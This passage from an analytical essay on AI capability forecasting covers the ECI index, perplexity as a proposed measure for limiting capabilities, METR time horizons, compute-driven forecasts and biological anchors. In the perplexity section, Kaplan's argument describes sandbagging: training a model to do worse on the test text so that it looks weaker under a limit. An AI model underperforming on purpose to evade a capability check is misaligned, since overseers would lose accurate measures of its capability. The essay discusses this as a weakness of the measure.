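The curve in u is also S-shaped, with two numbers for each benchmark, and it predicts the same score as the curve in θ for every model on every benchmark. But when θ rises by a constant amount each year, u grows exponentially, so we cannot tell from benchmark scores whether ability has grown linearly or exponentially. With a different change of scale, the record ECI scores before and after 2024 could fall on one straight line.

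Any such change leaves the order of the models and their release dates the same. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was the first non-reasoning model to outscore o1-mini, which came out five and a half months earlier. The length of that lead does not depend on how the scale is spaced.

Benchmark designers also choose questions to separate the models available at the time. Many of the newer tests cover mathematics, programming and reasoning, the abilities that reasoning models improved most. Adding such tests can tilt the index towards reasoning models, so part of the change of slope may come from the tests. An error in the slope of one new benchmark can also change the measured gap between old and new models, as the three-model example showed.

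A model's score depends on the mix of benchmarks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra an overall score of 166, with 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall but 167 for software engineering. The 6-point gap between Astra's two specialised scores equals about five months of progress at 14 points a year.

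Epoch AI lists further limitations. There is some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them to benchmarks more than other developers do, so the index may overstate these models' capabilities. Developers may also publish only their favourable results, an effect Epoch AI tries to limit by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards. A highly specialised model can score low even if it is very good in its own field.

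The new calculation method addresses the uncertainty in the scores but not their spacing. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) replaced the old fit with one that gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons of models. For example, Bogaart and colleagues report a 72 per cent probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. These probabilities assume that the statistical model is right.

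Small technical choices still affect the ECI, as Tim H (2026) pointed out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. On a logistic curve, a perfect score requires infinite ability, so the modeller has to replace it with a slightly lower score. The log-odds are 4.6 for 99 per cent and 6.9 for 99.9 per cent, so the choice of replacement can greatly change the estimated abilities of the strongest models.

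### The reply from prediction

The main defence of the index is that it predicts benchmark scores. For each benchmark, Epoch AI publishes a curve that converts an index value into an expected score. Ho and colleagues found that their model accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81 per cent on those with more than 40.

They also tested how well the combined score predicts a measure outside the benchmarks, METR's time horizon. They fitted a line from the combined score to the logarithm of the time horizon using about 60 per cent of the models METR had measured, then predicted the time horizons of the rest. The combined score accounted for 85 per cent of the variation. The median of the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data accounted for 62 per cent. FrontierMath reached 97 per cent, but on only about ten models.

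Fitting a curve to an individual benchmark requires many results, however. In Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, GPT-5 nano has an index value of 138.8 and scored 8 per cent on FrontierMath, while a medium-effort version of GPT-5 mini has a value of 142.0 and scored 19 per cent. A logistic curve through these two points predicts a score of about 93 per cent for a model at 155, roughly the highest index value at the end of 2025. The best FrontierMath score at that time was about 40 per cent.

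These results show that the index is useful, but they do not resolve the objection about spacing. The scale based on u would predict every benchmark score just as well. The index is also a good guide to time horizons, but time horizons have the same problem, since nobody knows whether each doubling of task length is an equal gain in ability.

A forecaster may not need to settle how the index should be spaced. To predict a benchmark score, one can use the index as Pimpale and colleagues used the Elo rating, extrapolating it by date and then reading the score off the benchmark's curve. Changing the index's scale doesn't change the forecast, provided that the forecaster converts both the trend and the curve to the new scale. The forecast does depend on the trend staying regular and on future models having the same relation between index and score. The spacing matters for claims about ability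 itself, such as the claim that AI is now improving more than twice as fast as in 2023.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

The choice of a capability measure became a policy question in late 2026. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed on 30 November that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Such an agreement needs a measure that every company can calculate, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity.

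Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, which Ho and colleagues used to measure text prediction in their 2024 regression. If a model gives the next three words of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, those probabilities have a product of 1/64 and a geometric mean of 1/4. The perplexity is the reciprocal of that mean, 4, so the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. Perfect prediction would give a perplexity of 1.

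Unlike the ECI, perplexity has a natural unit and doesn't require harder questions as models improve. But it depends on the text used to measure it, and the same fall in perplexity may not bring the same gain in useful ability at every level.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. The reasoning models of 2024 are a likely example. Much of their improvement came from reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers rather than accurate prediction of text, so perplexity would probably have shown little of the ECI's change of slope.

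Kaplan also argued that perplexity is easy to game. Under a limit, a developer would have a reason to make a model look weak, for example by training it to predict the test text slightly worse without making it less useful. Finally, Kaplan objected that the measure would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which they could use to make their models more capable without exceeding the limit.

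## METR's time horizon extrapolated by release date

Unlike the ECI, METR's time horizon has a natural unit, human working time. To extrapolate it, a forecaster needs only the horizon and release date of each leading model.

### How METR measures a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks that a computer can score, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the easiest, picking the shell script out of four file names, takes a person about three seconds. Fixing an error in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

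METR timed skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, in more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so two successes of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. METR estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no usable times.

Next they ran each AI agent about eight times on every task and marked each run as a pass or a fail. On the eight-hour machine learning tasks, an agent passed if it matched the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. Finally, they fitted a logistic curve to each agent's results:

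success = 1/(1 + e^(−k × (ln H − ln T)))

T is the length of the task. The fit determines the steepness k and the 50 per cent time horizon H. Setting success to 80 per cent and solving for T gives

80 per cent horizon = H × (1/4)^(1/k)

For example, if H is 120 minutes and k is 0.86, the curve predicts 64 per cent success on one-hour tasks and 23 per cent on eight-hour tasks. The 80 per cent horizon is 120 × 0.2, or 24 minutes.

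A model with a 50 per cent success rate on tasks of a given length may pass some of them every time and fail others every time. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon METR then put at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also does not measure how long an agent works, because agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

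### The seven-month doubling time

Kwa and colleagues regressed the logarithm of the horizon on release date. Horizons had risen from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, and the fit gave a doubling time of 207 days (95 per cent interval 166 to 240), or about 3.4-fold growth a year. The 80 per cent horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calculates from this that AI takes about 14 months to go from completing a task half the time to completing it 80 per cent of the time.

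Kwa and colleagues computed the interval by resampling the tasks and runs 10,000 times and refitting the line each time. The interval therefore accounts for chance in the choice of tasks, but not for the possibility that the trend itself changes. They trusted the slope more than any single horizon estimate, because an unusually hard set of tasks lowers every model's horizon by a similar factor, which shifts the line without changing its slope.

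Extending the line gave a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the post that accompanied the study, gave a more cautious estimate of the rate, one to four doublings a year. In the study, o3 was also above the long-run line by more than chance would easily explain.

### Time Horizon 1.1 and the faster trend

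In January 2026 METR released a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. The suite grew from 170 to 228 tasks, and the number estimated to take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models and compared the trends:

| Models in the fit | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
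| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR kept its old time horizon estimates for models from before 2023, which is partly why the long-run figure did not move. The other rows changed because the new tasks lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for recent ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, to 214 minutes. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different trends.

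The doubling time depends more on the starting year than on the task suite. The essay *METR Time Horizons* uses a doubling time of about 3.5 months (105 days), a compromise between four months for models from 2024 and 2025 and three months for models from 2025 alone.

Doubling times of 207 and 105 days lead to very different time horizons within two years. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours.

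1. Two years is 730 days. At 207 days per doubling there are 3.53 doublings, so the horizon grows 11.5-fold, to about 138 hours. This is a little under one working month.
2. At 105 days per doubling there are 6.95 doublings, so it grows 124-fold, to about 1,490 hours. This is almost nine working months.

The forecasts differ by a factor of almost 11. The horizon reaches one working month around April 2028 at the old rate and around March 2027 at the new one.

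The old rate has already produced one forecast that was too low. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest model in METR's original post, had a horizon of about one hour in early 2025. A year of growth at the old rate gives 3.4 hours, which is below the 5.3-hour lower bound of the interval for Opus 4.6. The new rate gives about 11 hours, but this doesn't test it, since the trend was fitted to models from the same period. The new rate, a doubling every 105 days, is about 3.5 doublings a year, which is still within METR's range of one to four.

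Forecasts that allowed for some acceleration were also too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, gave a median of 24 hours for the best horizon at the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. In March, when Opus 4.6 had already reached half that median, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a similar miss for horizons on tasks that a model must answer without first reasoning in writing. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had expected this horizon to exceed 7 minutes by 2028, but their rough estimate for GPT-6 Astra is already 15 to 40 minutes.

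### The end of the ruler

A horizon is only measurable if the suite contains tasks that the model usually fails. The strongest models have nearly run out of them, and their intervals have widened as a result:

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
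| Claude Mythos Preview | 16 hours or more | outside the reliable range |

The interval for Opus 4.6 spans a factor of 12, equal to a year of progress at the new rate and two years at the old one. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite, which has only five tasks that long.

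METR (2026) examined the problem in a March note on its modelling assumptions. It had just corrected a fitting mistake, and the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. When it then replaced Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with perfect scores, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. This happened because failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, so it reaches 50 per cent at a longer task length. With no tasks longer than 30 hours, there is little data on long tasks to correct the slope.

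Errors in the task lengths add to the uncertainty. METR had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the lengths of the others. According to the March note, four-fifths of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than labelled. Correcting for this might cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40 per cent, though METR stresses that this correction is uncertain. Most of these alternatives stay within the published interval, and METR regards the choice of tasks as a larger source of error than the choice of statistics.

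In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the psychologist Gary Marcus denies that models have exhausted the suite. He points out that there is plenty of room left at 80 per cent success, which is also closer to what users need. The 80 per cent horizon of Mythos Preview is about four hours, well inside the range of the tasks. But the 80 per cent horizon is more sensitive to the choice of curve. In METR's note, reasonable alternative curves lowered recent 50 per cent horizons by up to 35 per cent and raised 80 per cent horizons by up to 100 per cent. The gap between the two horizons has also widened. For Opus 4.6 the 80 per cent horizon was about 70 minutes, a tenth of the 50 per cent horizon, whereas the usual gap in the original study was four- to sixfold. Either the model was unusually unreliable for its ability, or noise had inflated its 50 per cent estimate.

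METR has since changed its tests. In September 2026 it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before release on five difficult tasks, including a low-budget version of a contest to train a small language model quickly and a test of conceptual reasoning (METR 2026). On 20 November METR published a new time-horizon chart, with much longer tasks than before and some more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the title of their post that capabilities relevant to AI research "are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure".

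*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information, states that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week and that horizons are still doubling every 3.6 months. Extrapolating from Opus 4.6 to the date of the new chart gives 31 hours at the old rate and 80 hours at the new one, and a 40-hour week falls between them. This is not strong evidence against either rate, because the tasks had changed and the starting point was very uncertain.

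### Three curves through the same points

Some forecasters expect the horizon to grow faster than exponentially, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. Their main argument is that an AI able to do anything a person can do would have no longest task, so its horizon would be infinite, which an exponential never reaches. Also, a one-year project probably requires few skills that a six-month project doesn't. Other forecasters expect an S-shaped curve, because they think growth depends on something that will run out. *METR Time Horizons* gives a version of this view, predicting that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing budgets and companies can no longer scale it up so quickly.

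Suppose that the horizon is 10 hours today and is currently doubling every 3.5 months. Three curves that agree on this have very different futures:

| Curve | One year ago | Two years from now |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 56 minutes | 1,160 hours |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 1 hour 26 minutes | about 20,000 hours |
| S-shaped, levelling off at 100 hours | 1 hour 1 minute | 93 hours |

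The exponential and the S-curve never differ by more than about 11 per cent in the past, while a typical interval for a single model covers a factor of two in each direction. METR gives this as its reason for not fitting an S-curve. Growth has not slowed so far, and the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so tiny changes in the data would greatly change the fitted ceiling.

The faster curve is easier to detect in past data, since it differs from the exponential by a factor of about 1.5 after one year and almost 4 after two. METR found that an exponential fitted models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola did. But the trend has since steepened, and Epoch AI's later comparison of curves did not settle whether the pace changed once, around 2024, or is still increasing.

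Even people who agree on acceleration have little basis for choosing its rate. If each doubling takes 5 per cent less time than the last, the horizon in the example reaches 2,900 hours after two years. If each takes 20 per cent less, the horizon becomes infinite after 17.5 months.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of task length adds the same difficulty. They found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

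Leading models crossed this flat stretch as their horizons rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so some of that rapid growth required little extra ability. Each doubling since then has required a larger gain in ability, yet the doublings have not slowed, which suggests that ability has risen faster. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially, but their result limits what anyone can infer about ability from that growth.

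### Dependence on the tasks and the people

METR's horizons describe well-specified tasks with automatic scoring, and other tasks give very different numbers. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified and found a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from the same period. They suspected the time labels on the easier SWE-bench problems were too short. Epoch AI's comparison found no acceleration on WeirdML.

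Five tasks can change a model's measured time horizon by hours. When METR recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 without the publicly available tasks, it fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all the difference came from the five RE-Bench tasks, in which an agent tries to improve a measurable result. Opus 4.6 seems especially good at such work. Developers could also train their models on the public tasks. *How to game the METR plot* objects that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, where the best models' horizons fell in 2025, and that the topics of those tasks were public. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them.

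Differences between fields are larger still. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) reports similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight, partly because the models have poor vision. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. If horizons in two fields double at the same rate, a 40- to 100-fold gap means a lag of three to four years at the old rate, or 18 to 23 months at the new one. METR found similar exponential trends in the other fields it examined, which supports reading the gap as a delay. But the method does not work everywhere. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance jobs, OpenAI found no relation between a job's price and a model's success, although price should be a fair guide to the hours involved.

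Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are unrealistic and that the group of people METR timed was too small and unrepresentative. Kwa and colleagues had already listed several of the ways the tasks differ from real work, including the absence of other agents to work with or against. They also scored their tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty and limited resources. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but improved on them about as fast as on the others.

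METR's own data support the complaint about the people it timed. Contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than a program's regular maintainers to fix the same problems, and a horizon based on maintainers' times would be shorter by about that factor. METR responds that a two-hour horizon refers to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. The people METR timed also failed about half of their attempts at the longer tasks, and METR left those failures out when it calculated task lengths.

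One could instead define the horizon as the task length at which the AI's success rate falls to the human rate. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* uses this definition to get the figure in its title, which is more than 800,000 years. If better-paid people would do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks, the same method gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 35.9 minutes.

Evidence from real work has appeared only recently. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete its researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a logistic curve to each month's two figures gives a 50 per cent horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. This implies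 a doubling time of about five months, between METR's old and new doubling times, although two points a month give only a rough estimate. The October horizon is far shorter than the working week on METR's new chart.

At 80 per cent success the gap is wider. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons inferred from the ECI are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam argues that the gap is growing. If so, METR's trend would overstate how fast AI is improving at real work, as well as how capable it is. His evidence that the gap is growing is weaker than his evidence that it exists, because it covers only a few months of 2026 and compares measured success with horizons inferred from another index.

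METR's November update also included tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Horizons may keep doubling on work that a computer can check while judgement improves more slowly, so a forecaster who uses the trend to predict when AI will automate research must assume that judgement will catch up.

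## Time horizon predicted from growth in compute

Whitfill and colleagues predict time horizons from growth in compute instead of release date. This lets them estimate what would happen if AI companies ran short of chips, which a forecaster who extrapolates by release date cannot do. In their model, the growth rate of the horizon is proportional to the growth rate of research compute, so if compute growth halves, horizon growth halves too.

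### From two trends to one equation

The model starts from the observation that METR's time horizon and research compute (training compute plus experiment compute) both grew at constant rates up to 2025, with the time horizon doubling about every seven months. Whitfill and colleagues estimated research compute for OpenAI, which has the longest record on both measures. They took its spending from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data, left out the cost of serving customers, and converted dollars into FLOP. The conversion required guesses about which chips OpenAI used, what they cost and how heavily it used them. On a logarithmic chart, both series are nearly straight lines with almost the same slope.

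The model then makes two assumptions. One is that the horizon H depends only on effective compute, through some smooth function F:

H = F(A × C)

The other is that algorithmic efficiency A follows the research production law from the first section, with experiment compute E as the only research input.

Write g_H, g_A, g_C and g_E for the four growth rates. Only the product of A and C matters, so a 1 per cent rise in either has the same effect on the horizon. If that effect is γ per cent, then

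g_H = γ × (g_A + g_C)

So far γ could change as effective compute grows. In the long run, the research production law gives g_A = (λ/β) × g_E. Substituting this gives

g_H = γ × (g_C + (λ/β) × g_E)

If a company divides its research compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, C and E both grow at the same rate as the total. Calling that rate g,

g_H = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

Both g_H and g stayed constant while effective compute grew enormously, and the model takes λ/β to be constant, so γ must have been the same at every scale. This makes F a power law, H = k × (A × C)^γ. If γ stays the same, horizon growth will remain the same multiple of compute growth. A forecaster can calculate this multiple by dividing past horizon growth by past compute growth, without knowing γ, λ or β.

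Separate estimates of the parameters give a similar multiple. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.454 and cite a value of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, so γ × (1 + λ/β) is about 0.89. The nearly equal slopes of OpenAI's two series imply a multiple of about 1.

### The test on two model families

A power law implies that, among models trained with the same methods at different sizes, the logarithm of the horizon rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute. The slope, γ, should be the same for all training methods. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families. They inferred most horizons from benchmark scores and also ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

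This gave 30 data points, to which they fitted a single slope, with a separate starting level for each combination of family and benchmark. The slope explained 90.6 per cent of the variation that the separate levels left unexplained (an R² of 0.906). An R² of 1 would mean that the points in every group lay on a straight line and that all the lines were parallel.

The lines levelled off somewhat for the largest models. One possible reason is that Meta trained all its Llama 3.1 models on the same text and varied only the number of parameters, from 8 billion to 405 billion. The larger models therefore had less text per parameter, whereas this ratio probably stayed closer to constant among the models METR has measured. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues used a published scaling law to calculate the loss each model should reach, and then the least compute that could reach that loss with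 the best balance of parameters and text. Plotting against this adjusted compute raised the R² to 0.949, although some levelling off remained.

The fitted slope of 0.454 means that ten times as much compute multiplies the horizon by about 2.8. The slope held roughly over four orders of magnitude in two model families from different companies, which is reasonable support for the first assumption. But two families are a small sample, and both came out before reasoning models became common, so the slope may differ for models that rely heavily on reinforcement learning. Whitfill and colleagues also point out that other models with a constant γ would pass the same test.

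The test provides no evidence about the second assumption, that experiment compute drives algorithmic progress, because algorithms are the same throughout a family. With λ/β at 0.95, that assumption accounts for almost half of the growth in effective compute.

The slope also gives another estimate of algorithmic progress, since the first equation rearranges to g_A = g_H/γ − g_C. This gives 3.5-fold progress a year, with a 95 per cent interval from about 1.9-fold to 37-fold. Unlike Ho and colleagues' regression on text prediction, this estimate includes gains from post-training, but it is very sensitive to γ. If the horizon doubles every 207 days and training compute grows 4.2-fold a year, a γ of 0.454 gives 3.5-fold progress a year, while a γ of 0.6 gives only 1.8-fold.

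### How a slowdown delays milestones

Suppose that the 50 per cent horizon is 5 hours today, the 80 per cent horizon is 75 minutes, and both double every seven months while research compute doubles every six months. After two years, compute growth slows to one doubling a year. Under the model, the horizons then double every 14 months.

| Milestone | Doublings needed | Old trend | With the slowdown | Delay |
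|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours at 50% | 3 | 21 months | 21 months | none |
| 160 hours at 50% | 5 | 35 months | 46 months | 11 months |
| 160 hours at 80% | 7 | 49 months | 74 months | 25 months |

A milestone reached before the slowdown is not delayed. After the slowdown, progress takes twice as long, so a later milestone is delayed by the time the old trend would have needed to reach it from that point. Milestones that require longer tasks or higher reliability are therefore delayed more.

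Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported by The Information. They assumed that FLOP per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate and that compute growth after 2030 would stay at its 2029–2030 rate. On this path, compute grows at about its past rate until roughly 2028 and then much more slowly. At 50 per cent reliability, a one-week horizon comes about two years later than on the simple trend, and a one-month horizon comes in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent reliability, a one-month horizon comes about seven years later than on the simple trend.

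These delays assume that the levelling off in the test was not real. Whitfill and colleagues also fitted a version in which γ falls as compute grows, which raised the R² to 0.972. In that version, the delay to a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven because each further gain requires more compute than the last. They therefore regard the main forecast as a lower bound on the delay if returns to compute are diminishing. They call the scenario primarily illustrative and built a web tool where users can enter their own compute path.

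### Other causes that grew at the same time

OpenAI's staff and spending grew along with its compute and its models' time horizons, so collinearity is a problem here too. The data determine the ratio of horizon growth to compute growth, but the claim that slower compute growth would slow horizon growth comes from the forecasting model's assumptions.

Whitfill and colleagues checked how much the result changes if research also needs people. They replaced E in the production law with E^(1−α) × L^α, where L is the number of researchers. They set α to 0.67, a value from Ho and Whitfill's work on OpenAI, and staff growth to 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then reduces horizon growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. The change is small because staff grew slowly and so contributed little to past progress. If the same investors pay for chips and salaries and cut both together, the reduction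 is again 50 per cent.

The estimate of staff growth matters, however, and Cunningham and colleagues put it at around threefold a year for leading companies. The table below applies the same formula to that rate, assuming that compute had been growing fourfold a year. The last row gives the results if algorithms keep improving at their old rate whatever happens to compute.

| What drives algorithmic progress | Fall in horizon growth when compute growth halves |
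|---|---|
| Experiment compute alone | 50% |
| Experiment compute, and staff growing 1.6-fold a year | about 45% |
| Experiment compute, and staff growing threefold a year | about 36% |
| Causes unaffected by compute | about 26% |

The larger omission is research done by AI. Whitfill and colleagues make experiment compute the only research input, so their model rules out a software-only singularity, in which automated researchers improve AI faster and faster without more chips. They acknowledge this and regard the model as accurate only until such a process begins.

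The formula that includes researchers gives a rough idea of how much AI labour would offset a slowdown in compute growth. If compute growth falls from fourfold to twofold a year, effective research labour has to grow about 6.7-fold a year, instead of 1.6-fold, to keep the horizon growing at its old rate. No company could hire people that fast for long, but AI assistance might supply the extra labour. Cunningham and colleagues quote an OpenAI statement from July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The model leaves out this compute because it is used for neither training nor experiments.

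Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster compute growth did not cause the acceleration it measured at Anthropic. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. After accounting for that compute, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. He uses a formula similar to the one above, with software progress proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

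In a July note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Tom Cunningham wrote that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". They listed several bottlenecks that could end an acceleration, including a shortage of compute, but did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

Past data may also exaggerate the effect of a slowdown in compute growth. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable new methods saved more compute at larger scales. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have looked for such methods because compute was growing. If compute stopped growing, developers might look instead for methods that work better at a fixed scale.

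### Compute and horizons in 2026

OpenAI's compute growth has not yet slowed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the company's capacity in units of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Capacity grew 3.7-fold in 2024, from 103,000 to 386,000, and 4.5-fold in 2025, to 1.74 million. Research compute grew somewhat less than the total in 2025, because research's share fell to about half. OpenAI has committed about 50 billion dollars to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that chip performance per dollar improves by 49 per cent a year. If that continues, triple the budget buys about 4.5 times the compute.

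There are signs of slower growth elsewhere. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI also notes that the world's total stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's stocks grew faster. The two companies can outgrow the total only by taking a larger share of it, which cannot continue indefinitely.

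Larger investments also take longer to produce usable compute. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costing 3 billion dollars takes one to two years to build, a site costing 10 to 30 billion takes two to three, and a new chip factory costing 300 billion takes four to five. If OpenAI's spending kept tripling from 50 billion dollars in 2026, it would pass 300 billion in 2028. Growth in training compute may slow before growth in total research compute does. About a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 came from longer training runs, and Epoch AI expects that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer.

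The simple trend and the compute-based forecast are almost the same curve until about 2028, so the horizons measured in 2026 can't be used to tell which is right. Both forecasts were too low for 2026. Working back from a one-month horizon in 2029 at seven months per doubling gives 2 to 5 hours for February 2026, depending on when in 2029 the horizon reaches one month. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, with a lower bound of 5.3 hours. The same calculation gives 2 to 6 hours for April, when METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

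The ratio between horizon growth and compute growth also seems to have changed. Epoch AI found that the horizon began growing about 40 per cent faster in October 2024. Under the model, compute growth would have had to speed up by the same proportion, for example from fourfold to sevenfold a year. But OpenAI's total capacity grew only 4.5-fold in 2025, and a smaller share of it went to research.

If the faster growth came from scaling up reinforcement learning, as *METR Time Horizons* argues, growth in horizons should return to roughly the old ratio once that scaling slows, though from a higher level. Marcus instead attributes much of the recent gain to tools such as code interpreters and the software built around models. Better tools could raise horizons without much more compute. If so, the old ratio would not return while the tools kept improving.

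Higher horizons in 2026 also shorten the forecast delays, because models reach more milestones before the slowdown. Starting from Opus 4.6, the 50 per cent horizon reaches one month by about April 2028 even at the old doubling time, so a slowdown that begins in 2028 would delay this milestone by months at most, rather than four years. The 80 per cent horizon of Mythos Preview was about four hours. At the old rate, it would reach one month in spring 2029, late enough for the slowdown to delay it. At the recent rate of one doubling every 105 days, it would reach one month in late 2027, before the slowdown.

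The slowdown in compute growth would still matter a great deal for real work. Naam calculates an 80 per cent horizon of about 16 minutes for tasks inside OpenAI, which is more than nine doublings short of one month. Those doublings would take until about the start of 2032 at the old rate, or the middle of 2029 at the new rate. Both dates fall after 2028, so the slowdown would delay the one-month horizon in either case, unless AI labour made up the difference.

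## Biological anchors: a compute requirement and three input trends

Forecasters who extrapolate time horizons must still decide how long a horizon AI would need to transform the economy. An older method produces a date directly. The forecaster estimates how much training compute a very capable AI system would need, projects how much a developer could afford in each future year, and finds the first year in which the affordable amount meets the requirement.

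Ajeya Cotra of the foundation Open Philanthropy announced the best-known forecast of this kind in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). She forecast the arrival of transformative AI, a model that, with many copies running, would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution. Her median date was 2050.

According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the earlier forecasters Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg based their dates for human-level AI on the number of operations the brain performs each second. In 1988 Moravec predicted 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. In about 2000, Kurzweil and Legg each predicted the late 2020s. Cotra instead asked how much compute it would take to train a system like the brain, which is far more than it takes to run one.

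### The compute requirement

Nobody knows how to count the computation that "trained" the human brain. Cotra used six answers, which she called biological anchors. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* lists her central estimates and the weight she gave to each, all for the algorithms of 2020:

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
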